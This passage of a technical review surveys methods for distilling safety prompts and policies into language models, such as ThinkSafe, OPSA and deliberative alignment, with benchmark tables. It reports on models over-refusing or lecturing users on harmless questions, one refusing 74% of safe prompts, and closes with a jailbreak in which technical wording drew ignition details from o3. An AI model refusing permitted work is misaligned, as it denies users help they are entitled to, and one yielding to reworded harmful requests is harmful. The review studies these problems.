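| 1% | An Asian stir-fry | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| 10% | A sexual activity in a pan | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| 25% | No definite answer; sex should be consensual | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| 50% | Refuses and calls the question offensive | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| 100% | Warns against sexual activity with a pan | 0.92 | 0.07 |

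The first answer is also useless, so adding safety data did not ruin a good reply here. But the first answer's mistake is at least about food, and the safety score rises as the answers move further from the question. If the first and last answers were the two candidates for a distillation example, Meta's rule would keep the last one, the warning about the pan, because its safety score is higher.

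On the pizza question, the rule replaced good answers. The lecture about "abomination" scored 0.70 for safety and 0.04 for helpfulness. The other five versions of the model accepted the invitation in character and scored between 0.81 and 0.92 for helpfulness, but four of them scored lower than the lecture for safety.

Rejecting any new answer that scores lower for helpfulness could filter out vague answers to harmless questions, but it would also reject good refusals. When a user asked how to cheat customers by selling them cars that don't run, the model declined and suggested legal alternatives. Its answer scored 0.95 for safety but only 0.20 for helpfulness. An answer that explained the fraud would probably have scored higher for helpfulness. The developer therefore needs to know whether a prompt is harmful before deciding how much weight to give the helpfulness score.

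Simple refusal counters would miss the elephant and fried-chicken answers too, since neither contains a stock refusal phrase. A more capable classifier can detect a refusal phrased in unusual words, but it still doesn't measure whether the user learned anything.

### How much the choice of test matters

Even when a test counts only plain refusals, its result depends on which harmless prompts it contains. Fu and colleagues retrained five models with ThinkSafe, then measured false refusals on XSTest and on WildJailbreak's benign prompts, using the same classifier for both.

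| Model | XSTest before | XSTest after | Benign WildJailbreak before | Benign WildJailbreak after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3.20% | 5.07% | 0.20% | 24.44% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.40% | 1.60% | 0.00% | 7.62% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.10% | 1.33% | 0.50% | 14.92% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 0.80% | 0.80% | 0.50% | 26.98% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 0.10% | 1.33% | 0.50% | 14.60% |

ThinkSafe has almost no effect on XSTest results, but on the other test of harmless questions it raises Qwen3-8B's refusal rate from one prompt in 200 to about one in seven. A developer who looked only at XSTest would miss this increase.

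This is probably because the two tests resemble harmful prompts in different ways. XSTest's questions are short and contain a dangerous-sounding word, and current models handle such questions well. WildJailbreak's benign prompts resemble jailbreaks in form, and the training data included harmful requests in jailbreak wording, so the students may have learned to treat the form itself as a warning sign.

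The retest doesn't show exactly how the original ThinkSafe models behave, because Fu and colleagues trained all of the weights, while Lee and colleagues used LoRA. The retrained Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to 1.1% of prompts on average, against 5.6% for the original, so it was probably more cautious in general. Fu and colleagues are also promoting their own method, OPSA. With OPSA, four of the five models refused fewer of the benign WildJailbreak prompts than with ThinkSafe, though Qwen3-8B still refused 11.3%. The fifth, Qwen3-1.7B, refused 20.8%, far more than with ThinkSafe.

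### Training on harmful prompts alone

In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues set out to teach a model to refuse requests about one part of a topic and answer those about the rest. A civics tutor, for example, might need to refuse requests for political propaganda but still answer factual questions about an election.

A language model generated about 40,000 requests for political manipulation. It divided the topic into subtopics, then into specific aims, and finally wrote requests in the voices of 38 personas. Qwen3-8B then answered the requests under an instruction that steered it toward refusing, much as in ThinkSafe, and the classifier WildGuard checked that each answer was a refusal.

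The first attempt produced no usable refusal for 8,009 prompts (19.88%). Dropping them would leave out the requests the model is least likely to refuse, which are probably the ones where it most needs training. López-Ávila and colleagues therefore retried each failed prompt, first with the same instruction and then with a stronger one. Only 79 prompts (0.20%) still had no usable refusal.

They also tried an easier fix, which was to attach a neutral refusal written for some other prompt. Such a refusal has to be generic enough to fit any prompt, so training on many of them could teach the model to give answers that ignore the question.

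After four passes of training on the set completed by retries, Qwen3-8B refused 84.75% of new requests for political manipulation, up from 9.47%. Its average rate of unsafe answers on HarmBench, StrongReject and WildJailbreak fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, although none of the training prompts came from those tests. But it also refused 74% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 2%.

This result is the clearest evidence for the last two steps of the causal account. After training on requests for political manipulation, the model refused most of a set of harmless questions, which were mainly about other subjects. The training data contained no harmless prompts, so the model had no examples of when not to refuse. The 74% refusal rate also makes the near-perfect safety score much less impressive, as López-Ávila and colleagues point out.

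### Why harmless examples get a different loss

The remedy is to add harmless prompts with proper answers. López-Ávila and colleagues train on these with a KL loss and keep the ordinary supervised loss for the refusals. For a harmless prompt $x$ and a stored answer $y$, the KL loss is

$$\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big),$$

where $p_0$ is a frozen copy of the model from before safety training and $p_\theta$ is the model in training.

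One loss trains the model to refuse harmful prompts, and the other, a KL loss, is meant to keep its behavior on harmless prompts unchanged. The KL loss starts at zero because the two copies of the model are identical at first, so it affects the weights only once the refusal training has made the model drift.

The supervised loss would change even a model that needed no correction. Suppose the model starts its answer to some harmless question with "Sure" 60% of the time, and the stored answer starts with "Sure". The loss pushes that 60% towards 100%. Over many samples of the model's own answers, these pushes roughly cancel out, but with another model's answers they add up and shift the model towards the other model's habits.

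With the KL loss, the stored answer only supplies the positions at which to compare the two copies, as the text corpus does in Anthropic's original method. It still matters which model wrote the answer, because if another model wrote it, the loss compares the copies at positions that the student might seldom reach in its own writing.

The results are consistent with this. López-Ávila and colleagues added about 5,000 harmless prompts from SafeChain, first with SafeChain's own answers, which came from an external model, and then with answers from Qwen3-8B that WildGuard had confirmed were not refusals. With refusals from single attempts, switching to Qwen3-8B's answers cut XSTest refusals from 15.20% to 5.20%, and with the neutral refusals added, from 25.20% to 4.40%. Unsafe answers rose modestly.

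The switch changed both the source of the answers and whether anyone had checked them, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. Chance may also have played a part, since XSTest refusals changed by as much as 8 points when the researchers repeated three other training runs with a different random seed.

A KL loss doesn't fix vagueness the model already had, because it keeps the model's original answers to harmless questions. Qwen3-8B originally refused only 2% of XSTest's safe prompts, so its answers were worth preserving. But a model that already lectured its users would continue to do so. The check on the answers wouldn't catch this either, since a vague answer isn't a refusal.

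### Harmless prompts that sound dangerous

General harmless prompts may contain few of the features that trigger false refusals, so López-Ávila and colleagues also generated 11,955 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. These cover 18 types, including words with two meanings, violent figures of speech and questions about historical atrocities.

Adding them to the refusal data sharply cut XSTest refusals. However, ten of the 18 types match the categories from which XSTest is built, so this result probably overstates the benefit for other harmless questions. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of the effect on safety. According to its main text, unsafe answers fell, but according to a figure caption, they rose from near zero. The caption is more plausible, since refusal training alone had already brought unsafe answers close to zero.

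The most precise remedy is to have a language model turn each harmful prompt into two new prompts on the same subject, a harmful one that the student should refuse and a harmless one that it should answer. In one pair, the harmless prompt is a question about the Australian Border Force's role in carrying out the 2020 refugee policy, and the harmful prompt is a request to argue that the force's enforcement was malicious and deserves condemnation.

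This means the student has to distinguish harmful from harmless questions that share a subject and much of their vocabulary. A student that relies on those features will do badly on one group or the other, as in the example with "bomb".

López-Ávila and colleagues tested the method on 1,539 new pairs, each with a harmful prompt and its harmless twin. Adding about 5,000 harmless twins to the training data cut the refusal rate on harmless prompts from 32.94% to 4.16%, but also lowered it on harmful prompts from 91.88% to 87.72%. The model answered about 443 more harmless prompts and about 64 more harmful ones. The drop on harmless prompts is far larger than the differences between random seeds, which were at most 6.5 points.

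The value of this trade depends on what the model answers by mistake. Sixty-four extra pieces of one-sided political writing are tolerable in most settings, and many people would consider the request to condemn the Border Force legitimate. The same trade would be much worse if the harmful prompt in each pair asked for help with weapons.

The benefit is also mostly limited to prompts similar to the pairs. In another comparison, the researchers added checked harmless twins to training data that already included the SafeChain examples, and trained for twelve passes. Qwen3-8B's refusals of harmless twins fell from 53.0% to 4.6%, but its XSTest refusals stayed at 13.2%. A DeepSeek model of similar size went from 82.0% to 28.7% on the twins, while its XSTest refusals rose slightly, from 18.0% to 19.2%. A developer who uses pairs therefore needs them for every subject where false refusals matter.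 This evidence all concerns one topic and mostly one model.

### Improving the teacher's answers

Harmless training examples limit where the caution spreads, but they don't change the teacher's own answers. A developer can also try to make the teacher give fewer vague answers.

Zheng and colleagues did this by training the safety prompt itself. They replaced its words with adjustable numbers, left the model's weights alone, and used labelled questions to push harmful ones towards refusal and harmless ones away from it. For each question, the main part of the loss is

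$$-\,l \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-l)\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big),$$

where $l$ is 1 for a harmful question and 0 for a harmless one, and $\Delta$ is the change in the question's refusal score compared with the original prompt. The optimised prompt no longer has to shift every question the same way. Starting from Meta's safety prompt, this cut compliance on a separate set of harmful requests from 10.3% to 1.4% without harming general performance. Such a prompt might make a better teacher for context distillation, but Zheng and colleagues used it only as a prompt.

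Another option is to distil a second time, with a preprompt that asks for fuller answers. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, did something like this with Dromedary, an assistant built on the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. They first gave the base model 16 written principles and five worked examples and had it answer questions, then fine-tuned it on those answers without the principles. The resulting model tended to be too brief, and it sometimes recited Wikipedia passages without addressing the question.

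Sun and colleagues then gave this model a prompt that encouraged long, detailed answers and distilled those answers into a new copy of the base model. They used this second distillation to fix terse and indirect answers, but the indirectness was not a safety problem. Asking for detail would not necessarily help with the elephant question, because the vague reply is already a full paragraph and a teacher prompted for detail could just produce a longer lecture.

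Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *SHARD*, aim directly at refusals and generic safety text. Their method has four steps:

1. The model rewrites a sensitive prompt so that it expresses a plausible harmless need, following guidelines drawn from moral philosophy.
2. The model uses the rewritten prompt to revise its original answer.
3. A judge model compares the two answers, and the developer keeps the revision only if it is more helpful.
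4. The model trains on the kept revisions, each paired with the original prompt.

This method resembles Llama 2's stage, but the added context suggests that the user means well, whereas Meta's preprompts suggested danger. The filter also selects for helpfulness instead of safety. In a test on seven models, the judge preferred the trained Llama 3.1 8B on 89.7% of prompts and the original on 9.1%. The Phi and Qwen models also improved, but the two Mistral models did not.

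The judge rated nearly all the new answers as safe as the old ones. The same judge had chosen the training answers, which could inflate the results, but two other judges that weren't used for filtering agreed with it. The first judge matched the majority of human raters on 75.5% of a small sample of helpfulness comparisons, so it is a usable but fairly rough measure.

Manoranjan and colleagues also broke down the results of the rewriting step, before any training, by how harmful the prompt looked. On explicitly harmful prompts, the judge preferred the revised answer 63.4% of the time and the original 21.4%. On plainly harmless prompts, it preferred the revised and original answers about equally often (31.9% and 32.0%). The method helps mostly where the original model refused outright and the user had some legitimate need.

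The rewriting did worst on prompts about fairness and justice, the category closest to the elephant and fried-chicken questions. On those prompts, the judge preferred the original answer 40.9% of the time and the revision 32.9%. Manoranjan and colleagues explain that the models already gave balanced answers to many of these prompts, and that rewriting made the answers more abstract and less direct.

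## Training on the model's own attempts

Most safety versions of context distillation train on stored answers with the ordinary supervised loss, which weights every token equally. Suppose a model's refusal to write a phishing email is 300 tokens long. The first ten or so, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", largely determine whether it refuses. The rest explain why and suggest alternatives, yet they supply about 290 of the 300 terms in the loss.

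Tokens with equal weight in the loss can still affect the student differently. The supervised loss pushes a token's logit up by $1 - q$, where $q$ is the probability that the student already gives that token, so an unexpected "I'm sorry" gets a stronger push than a predictable word later on. But if the later tokens get an average push of 0.2, their pushes total 58, against at most 10 for the opening. Many of these later pushes only affect wording, such as "illegal" instead of "against the law". ThinkSafe stores only one answer per prompt and trains on it three times, so these pushes have little chance to cancel out, and the student probably learns some accidental wording.

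In on-policy training, the student trains on its own answers instead of stored ones. A frozen teacher that has the preprompt in its context provides target probabilities for each token. The loss is zero wherever the two models assign the same probabilities, regardless of which token the student generated.

### On-Policy Context Distillation

In February 2026, Ye and colleagues applied this method to system prompts, including one they label "safety". The task was content moderation, in which the model read a short text, identified whether it was hateful or offensive, and explained its answer. The system prompt includes instructions to be factually accurate, pay attention to tone and give a balanced view, but no instruction to refuse anything. The table shows accuracy on 500 test texts.

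| Model | No prompt | With prompt | Off-policy student | On-policy student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.7% | 75.3% | 77.2% | 79.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.3% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.1% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 78.1% |

Both kinds of student beat the prompted model, but the comparison favours the students because Ye and colleagues averaged the three checkpoints that did best on the test itself. The gaps between the two students are small, given that a test of this size has a standard error of nearly 2 points. The smaller Llama model's 30.7% is below what guessing would give on a yes-or-no question, so the model probably often failed to answer in the required format.

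The evidence on side effects is a little more encouraging. After distilling the safety prompt from Qwen2.5 7B into the 3B model, Ye and colleagues tested the student on medical questions. The on-policy student kept its original accuracy and scored about 4 points higher than the off-policy one.

They also found that the teacher should stay frozen. Accuracy on a box-pushing puzzle was 53.9% with a frozen teacher, but 18.8% when the teacher shared the student's weights and changed with it. On the medical prompt, accuracy was 56.8% with a frozen teacher and 50.0% with shared weights. Changing the teacher also changed the outputs the student was trained to match, and training sometimes diverged.

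### OPSA

Fu and colleagues applied on-policy training to refusals in May 2026. Their method, OPSA, needs no stored answers and no filter, only prompts labelled harmful or harmless. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{x} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid c(x), x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big),$$

where $p_0$ is the frozen teacher, $p_\theta$ the student, $y$ the student's own answer, and $c(x)$ a preprompt that depends on the label. In the main experiments, they replaced this forward KL with an equal mix of forward and reverse KL.

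For harmful prompts, Fu and colleagues use the stronger of the two forceful preprompts described earlier, which allows only a brief refusal. For harmless prompts, they give the teacher a second preprompt saying that the request is safe and to answer it fully, without refusing or adding safety disclaimers. ThinkSafe's teacher answers harmless prompts with no instruction. The second preprompt could reduce vague answers as well as false refusals, but Fu and colleagues only counted refusals.

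To find where the teacher's corrections fall, they took 500 answers that Qwen3-0.6B had written to harmful prompts and measured the divergence between the model with and without the harmful-prompt preprompt. The divergence was highest in the first ten tokens and faded after about the thirtieth. It was also concentrated on certain tokens, including "Sure", "Here", "Certainly" and formatting marks that open a document.

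A student trained with ThinkSafe still diverged from this teacher throughout the answer, including at the start. It became less likely to write some of the usual compliant openings, but its probability of writing the formatting marks fell much less. OPSA's student matched the teacher more closely, though this comparison is partly circular because OPSA trains the student to match that teacher.

The first few tokens also don't fully determine the rest of an answer. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes an answer from a partly trained student that opens with "I'm sorry" and then offers information about tools for scraping email addresses. Later in training, the same student refused outright.

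### Teacher flip rate

On-policy training can only help if the preprompt changes what the teacher would do. Fu and colleagues measure this before training with the teacher flip rate:

$$\mathrm{TFR}(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{answer to } x_i \text{ is unsafe without } c \text{ and safe with } c\big].$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are harmful prompts, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The model always picks its most likely next token, so its responses are not random. The table applies the formula to ten invented requests.

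| Request | No preprompt | Mild preprompt | Strict preprompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forge a doctor's note | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
| Write a phishing email | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
| Break into a neighbour's shed | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |
| Track an ex-partner's phone | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |
| Sell fake concert tickets | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |
| Cheat a drug test | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |
| Play a hacker who explains an attack | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
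| Build a pipe bomb | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Poison a dog | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Threaten a witness | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| **Flip rate** | | **20%** | **60%** |

Only the first seven requests can flip, so the highest possible rate is 70%. The flip rate doesn't count the one safe answer that the strict preprompt made unsafe. It also leaves out harmless requests, so a preprompt that made the model refuse everything would get the highest possible rate. A search for the highest flip rate therefore tends to select a preprompt that makes the model refuse too often, and OPSA relies on the second preprompt to limit this.

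Fu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write 30 candidate preprompts that varied in strength, length, framing, level of detail and style of refusal. The mild preprompt and the two forceful ones discussed earlier came from this pool. Preprompts with higher flip rates were followed by fewer harmful answers after training. For Qwen3-1.7B, the three flip rates were 19.0%, 58.0% and 66.3%, and the trained models gave harmful answers to 41.9%, 15.9% and 9.3% of HarmBench prompts. For R1-Distill-1.5B, the flip rates were 9.0%, 35.0% and 54.3%, and the harmful answer rates were 75.8%, 40.1% and 34.7%. The order was the same for Qwen3-0.6B.

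This supports using the flip rate to discard weak preprompts with little compute. It is less useful for choosing between strong ones, because the three preprompts ranked the same way in every model, and the results can't separate the flip rate from how forceful the preprompts are. The flip rates also came from HarmBench prompts and the same classifier that judged the trained models, so OPSA's HarmBench results could be slightly too favorable, though this doesn't apply to the other tests.

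The flip rate also tests a teacher that writes its own answer from the first token, but during training the teacher has to continue from whatever the student wrote. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measure the effect of this directly in *EOPSA* with the teacher rescue rate. They let the student write the first $t$ tokens of an answer to a harmful prompt, have the teacher finish it, and count how often the finished answer is safe. The rate fell steeply as $t$ grew.

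This changes how to interpret the finding about the first ten tokens, because a small divergence later in an answer could mean either that no correction is needed or that the student's harmful text has led the teacher to predict more of it.

### Results on five models

Fu and colleagues compared OPSA with their five retrained ThinkSafe models, described earlier, using prompts from the same source for both methods. Their safety score is 100 minus the average of five percentages: harmful answers on HarmBench, StrongReject and WildJailbreak, and false refusals on XSTest and on WildJailbreak's benign prompts. Higher is better for both measures in the table.

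| Model | Safety, ThinkSafe | Safety, OPSA | Reasoning, untrained | Reasoning, ThinkSafe | Reasoning, OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 82.69 | 88.18 | 51.72 | 44.32 | 47.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.85 | 92.90 | 71.42 | 67.78 | 72.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.08 | 96.38 | 84.04 | 83.31 | 86.58 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 69.23 | 78.08 | 61.23 | 57.61 | 60.94 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 90.80 | 93.12 | 73.00 | 71.06 | 71.76 |

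On average, OPSA scored 4.00 points higher than ThinkSafe for safety and 3.04 points higher for reasoning. The models' reasoning scores fell by an average of 0.4 points from their original level with OPSA, compared with 3.5 with ThinkSafe. More than half of OPSA's reasoning advantage comes from HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, and most of the rest comes from GPQA. On the two mathematics tests, OPSA's average advantages were 0.9 and 1.5 points.

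The safety advantage was largest in the small models, which had the most room to improve. Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers slightly more often with OPSA than with ThinkSafe (1.9% against 1.1%), but it scored higher with OPSA because it made fewer false refusals.

Qwen3-1.7B is the main exception. OPSA cut its harmful answers to 3.9%, compared with 13.8% for ThinkSafe, but also raised false refusals on WildJailbreak's benign prompts (20.79%, against 7.62%). The safety score still rose by 3.05 points, partly because it includes three tests of harm and only two of false refusal. If harm and false refusal counted equally, the gain would be 1.3 points. The model refused a fifth of these benign prompts even though its teacher was explicitly instructed not to refuse them, and many developers would reject a model with that refusal rate.

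OPSA kept its overall advantage with only a tenth of the prompts, leading by 8.3 points on Qwen3-0.6B and 5.5 on R1-Distill-1.5B. Robustness to attackers who adapt their methods to the model improved unevenly.

### ThinkSafe's own comparison

Lee and colleagues tested on-policy distillation too, on Qwen3-0.6B, and came away less impressed. They also tried GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and learns from how they compare. Each answer $i$ gets a reward $r_i$, and training strengthens or weakens the answer in proportion to

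$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

In their version, the model wrote eight answers. The reward for each was the guard model's estimated probability that it was safe, plus a point for correctly formatted reasoning. Suppose all eight are correctly formatted, one is a refusal with a safety estimate of 0.9, and the other seven comply and get 0.1. Then $\hat{A}$ is 2.65 for the refusal and −0.38 for each of the others. Every token in the refusal gets 2.65, whether or not it contributed to the decision to refuse. If all eight answers comply, the model has no refusal to learn from.

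A fourth method, ThinkSafe with KL, uses the supervised loss for refusals and a KL loss for harmless prompts, much like López-Ávila and colleagues' method. The safety figures below are Lee and colleagues' usual average of harmful answers and XSTest refusals, so lower is better.

| Method | Safety average | Reasoning | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.22 | 44.95 | |
| ThinkSafe | 29.65 | 43.97 | 3.05 |
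| ThinkSafe with KL | 26.4 | 45.5 | 3.45 |
| On-policy distillation | 28.9 | 45.7 | 37.2 |
| GRPO | 37.0 | 45.7 | 21.3 |

On-policy distillation did slightly better than plain ThinkSafe on both measures, so the two papers' results point in the same direction. But the 0.75-point safety gap could easily be chance, and on-policy distillation took twelve times as many hours. ThinkSafe with KL was safer still and had almost the same reasoning score.

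That last result suggests that much of on-policy training's benefit for reasoning comes from matching whole distributions. ThinkSafe with KL does this for harmless prompts, using text the frozen model generated in advance, so the student doesn't have to generate any during training.

Training on the model's own attempts also probably needs less than 37.2 hours. Generating ThinkSafe's dataset took 0.45 hours, so three passes of fresh answers would take under an hour and a half at that speed. Most of the extra time must have gone elsewhere, perhaps to running the teacher over every answer and generating in small batches, which uses GPUs inefficiently. Lee and colleagues trained on eight examples at a time, whereas Fu and colleagues had the student answer 128 prompts per step.

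### Why the two papers disagree

On Qwen3-0.6B, Fu and colleagues found that OPSA scored 5.49 points higher than ThinkSafe on safety. Lee and colleagues' results differ partly because they didn't test false refusals on WildJailbreak's benign prompts, where OPSA had its largest advantage on this model. Without that test, Fu and colleagues' figures give OPSA a lead of 2.7 points.

The reasoning tests also used different length limits. Fu and colleagues cut answers off at 4,096 tokens, while Lee and colleagues allowed 32,768. Reasoning models often write at length, and a model that reaches the limit before giving its answer usually fails the question. A training method that shortens the reasoning could therefore raise scores under the tighter limit without making the model more capable.

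Lee and colleagues also used LoRA, whereas Fu and colleagues trained all of the weights. Full fine-tuning can do more damage, so a gentler method has more to prevent. Plain ThinkSafe lowered Qwen3-0.6B's reasoning score by only 1 point in the LoRA experiment, but by 7.4 points with full fine-tuning, though on a different set of tests.

The choice of preprompt may matter most. Lee and colleagues gave their on-policy teacher the short ThinkSafe instruction, while Fu and colleagues searched for a much stronger one and added the preprompt for harmless requests. A weak preprompt should hurt on-policy training more than ThinkSafe, because ThinkSafe's guard discards unsafe answers before training. On-policy training has no such guard, and the teacher has to correct an answer that may already be going wrong.

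The direction of the KL divergence probably matters less. Lee and colleagues used reverse KL, but Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B with forward KL, reverse KL and an equal mix of the two, and got similar safety scores of 88.80, 88.48 and 88.18. The mix gave harmful answers most often and false refusals least often. One would expect a mix to fall between forward and reverse KL, so some of these differences are probably noise.

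It is unclear whether Fu and colleagues also gave the searched preprompt to their ThinkSafe baseline. They use the same symbol for the baseline's instruction and the searched preprompt, which suggests they did, but they also call the baseline a faithful reproduction of ThinkSafe, which used the short instruction. In their token-by-token comparison, they built the ThinkSafe student from material Lee and colleagues had released.

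The reproduced Qwen3-0.6B baseline gave harmful answers to 7.6% of HarmBench prompts, compared with 40.4% for the original ThinkSafe model. Fu and colleagues attribute the stronger baseline to full fine-tuning, but a more forceful preprompt would have the same effect, so the results don't show whether full fine-tuning was responsible.

If the baseline used the short instruction, the 4-point advantage comes from a better preprompt as well as on-policy training. In Fu and colleagues' tests, switching between the two most forceful preprompts changed the safety score by 1.1 to 2.5 points, and the mild preprompt scored 10 to 20 points lower than the strongest. The cleanest test would be to generate ThinkSafe's answers with OPSA's two preprompts, train one student on them with a token-by-token KL loss, and compare it with a student that writes its own answers.

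### Correcting fewer tokens

If the useful corrections fall on a few tokens, a developer could train on those alone. Liu and colleagues found that about 8% of tokens account for 80% of the total divergence between teacher and student. But when they sorted these tokens by meaning, 71% had nothing to do with safety, and this unrelated 71% accounted for just over half of the group's divergence. It included punctuation, common function words, and tokens that both models preferred but with different confidence.

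This weakens one argument for OPSA. A large divergence shows where the preprompt changes the teacher's writing, whether in style or in the decision to refuse. An instruction to be brief, for example, would change many words that don't affect safety.

Their method, EOPSA, therefore stops the student's answer at the longest length where the teacher still rescues enough answers, and extends this limit as the student improves. It also trains only at positions where the two models' preferred tokens suggest a move towards refusing or checking for harm, such as from "The" to "Wait". A language model lists these tokens for each model family beforehand.

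EOPSA roughly halves the computation spent on the student's answers and trains on about 2% of the tokens. Liu and colleagues report that it produces better safety and reasoning than training on every token, in models of up to 32 billion parameters. A fixed list of words could miss a refusal phrased in an unexpected way.

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) restricts the loss to part of the vocabulary instead of to certain positions. Its teacher is a copy of the model with a fixed "refusal direction" added to its internal state instead of a preprompt, so this isn't strictly context distillation. The loss is computed only on the 50 tokens that this change promotes most consistently. With only 100 harmful prompts, the method reduced Qwen2.5-7B's average rate of harmful answers across seven tests from 4.6% to 1.5%, while the model's average score on general abilities stayed at about 69%.

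That teacher refuses harmless requests as readily as harmful ones, but the student doesn't seem to have learned to do the same. On AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary instructions, the student's answers beat those of a reference model 94.0% of the time, compared with 96.0% before training. It would have done much worse if it had started refusing everyday requests. The test provides little evidence about harmless requests that sound dangerous, which are the most likely to be wrongly refused.

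Another option is to fine-tune the teacher first so that its answers are less uniformly short or over-cautious, as *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) does.

### Does the safety last?

Shang and colleagues compared on-policy and off-policy training with the same teacher, then tested what the student retained after fine-tuning for another purpose. The teacher was SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had rewritten unsafe web pages as safe text or refusals before pretraining. The student had the same size and design but was pretrained in the ordinary way.

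On four tests of harmful requests, the on-policy student gave harmful answers 0.16% of the time and the off-policy student 0.31%. After one pass of fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, the rates rose to 5.16% and 15.47%. A model with ordinary safety training and no distillation went from 2.58% to 14.16%, so the off-policy student's advantage over that model did not last.

The methods also differed in KL direction, but the gap is large, and tests run right after training would not have shown it. But the gap may not carry over to context distillation. When Shang and colleagues repeated the on-policy training with a teacher that had learned safety only after pretraining, the student's rate was 15.82%, up from 1.78% with SafeLM as the teacher. A prompted copy of an ordinary chat model is closer to that second teacher than to SafeLM.

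## Distilling written safety policies together with reasoning

ThinkSafe's instruction and OPSA's preprompts for harmful requests label a request as harmful without explaining why. Since late 2024, several developers have distilled a longer context, a written safety policy. The teacher reads the policy, reasons about how it applies to the request, and answers. The student trains on both the reasoning and the answer, with the policy removed, so it has to learn to recall and apply the rules.

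### What a policy adds to a short preprompt

A one-line preprompt brings out judgements that the model can already make, but it doesn't convey which limits a particular developer has chosen. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two such limits in OpenAI's policy on wrongdoing. A model may describe car thieves' methods, but only as a broad overview of what is commonly known. If a user declares an intention to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give even general information that it could give to other people. A model prompted to be "responsible" might follow both of these rules or neither.

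The reasoning also shows which rule applied, which a refusal alone doesn't. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), which introduced the method, includes a request written in ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher. The user wants an untraceable payment method for a pornographic website so that the police can't find them. OpenAI's o1 model refuses. A student trained only on this refusal could learn to refuse questions about pornographic websites. But according to o1's reasoning, running such a site might be legal, and the problem is hiding from the police. A student that also trains on the reasoning can learn to separate the subject from the intent. In the earlier example with the word "bomb", teaching that distinction took extra harmless prompts.

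For a request $x$ in safety category $k$, let $s_k$ be the policy text for that category, $z$ the reasoning and $y$ the answer. The student minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{(z,y)}\big[\log p_\theta(z \mid x) + \log p_\theta(y \mid x, z)\big],$$

where the pairs $(z, y)$ come from the teacher's distribution $p_0(z, y \mid s_k, x)$ after filtering. The first term trains the student to recall and apply the rules, and the second trains it to answer in line with its reasoning. Snell and colleagues' extractor removed the working from their addition problems. Here the developer keeps the working, and because it refers to the policy, parts of the policy's content end up in the weights. Llama 2's answer templates also depended on the category, but they only prescribed the form of the answer.

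### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI published its method, deliberative alignment, in December 2024 and used it to train its o-series reasoning models. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. For each safety-related prompt, put the policy text for its category in the system prompt, and have the model write its reasoning and an answer.
3. Have a judge model that can read the policy score the results, and discard the poor ones.
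4. Remove the policy and fine-tune the model on the remaining examples.
5. Continue with reinforcement learning, using a judge that can read the policy to supply the reward.

Steps 2 to 4 are context distillation with a filter. The teacher has had no safety training, so the caution in its answers must come from the policy and whatever it learned about harm in pretraining. In step 5, the model learns from its own responses, as in OPSA, but it gets a score for each response instead of a target for every token.

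People write the policy but none of the reasoning or answers. This matters because fewer people are qualified to label models' answers as the models improve, according to the paper's introduction, which is reprinted in the bilingual commentary *LLMs之o3*. The introduction also summarises an experiment in which supervised fine-tuning gave the model a strong starting point and reinforcement learning then refined its safety reasoning. The finished model's results therefore can't be credited to distillation alone.

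OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. None of the others matched o1's combination of resisting StrongReject jailbreaks and answering XSTest's safe prompts. This is encouraging, because stronger refusal preprompts tended to reduce harmful answers but increase false refusals. However, the models differ in many ways, including whether they reason at length before answering, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the policy text helped. The training also carried over well to unfamiliar kinds of safety problems.

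### What OpenAI changed next

In August 2025, Yuan and colleagues reported a weakness in o3, another model trained with deliberative alignment. It gave full details when they asked in technical language for the electrical specifications needed to ignite a pyrotechnic compound remotely, but refused when they opened the same request with "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance". In its reasoning for the refusal, o3 cited a rule about weapons, while the published excerpt of its reasoning on the first request doesn't mention the policy. A model can evidently learn a rule and still fail to apply it when a request sounds innocent.

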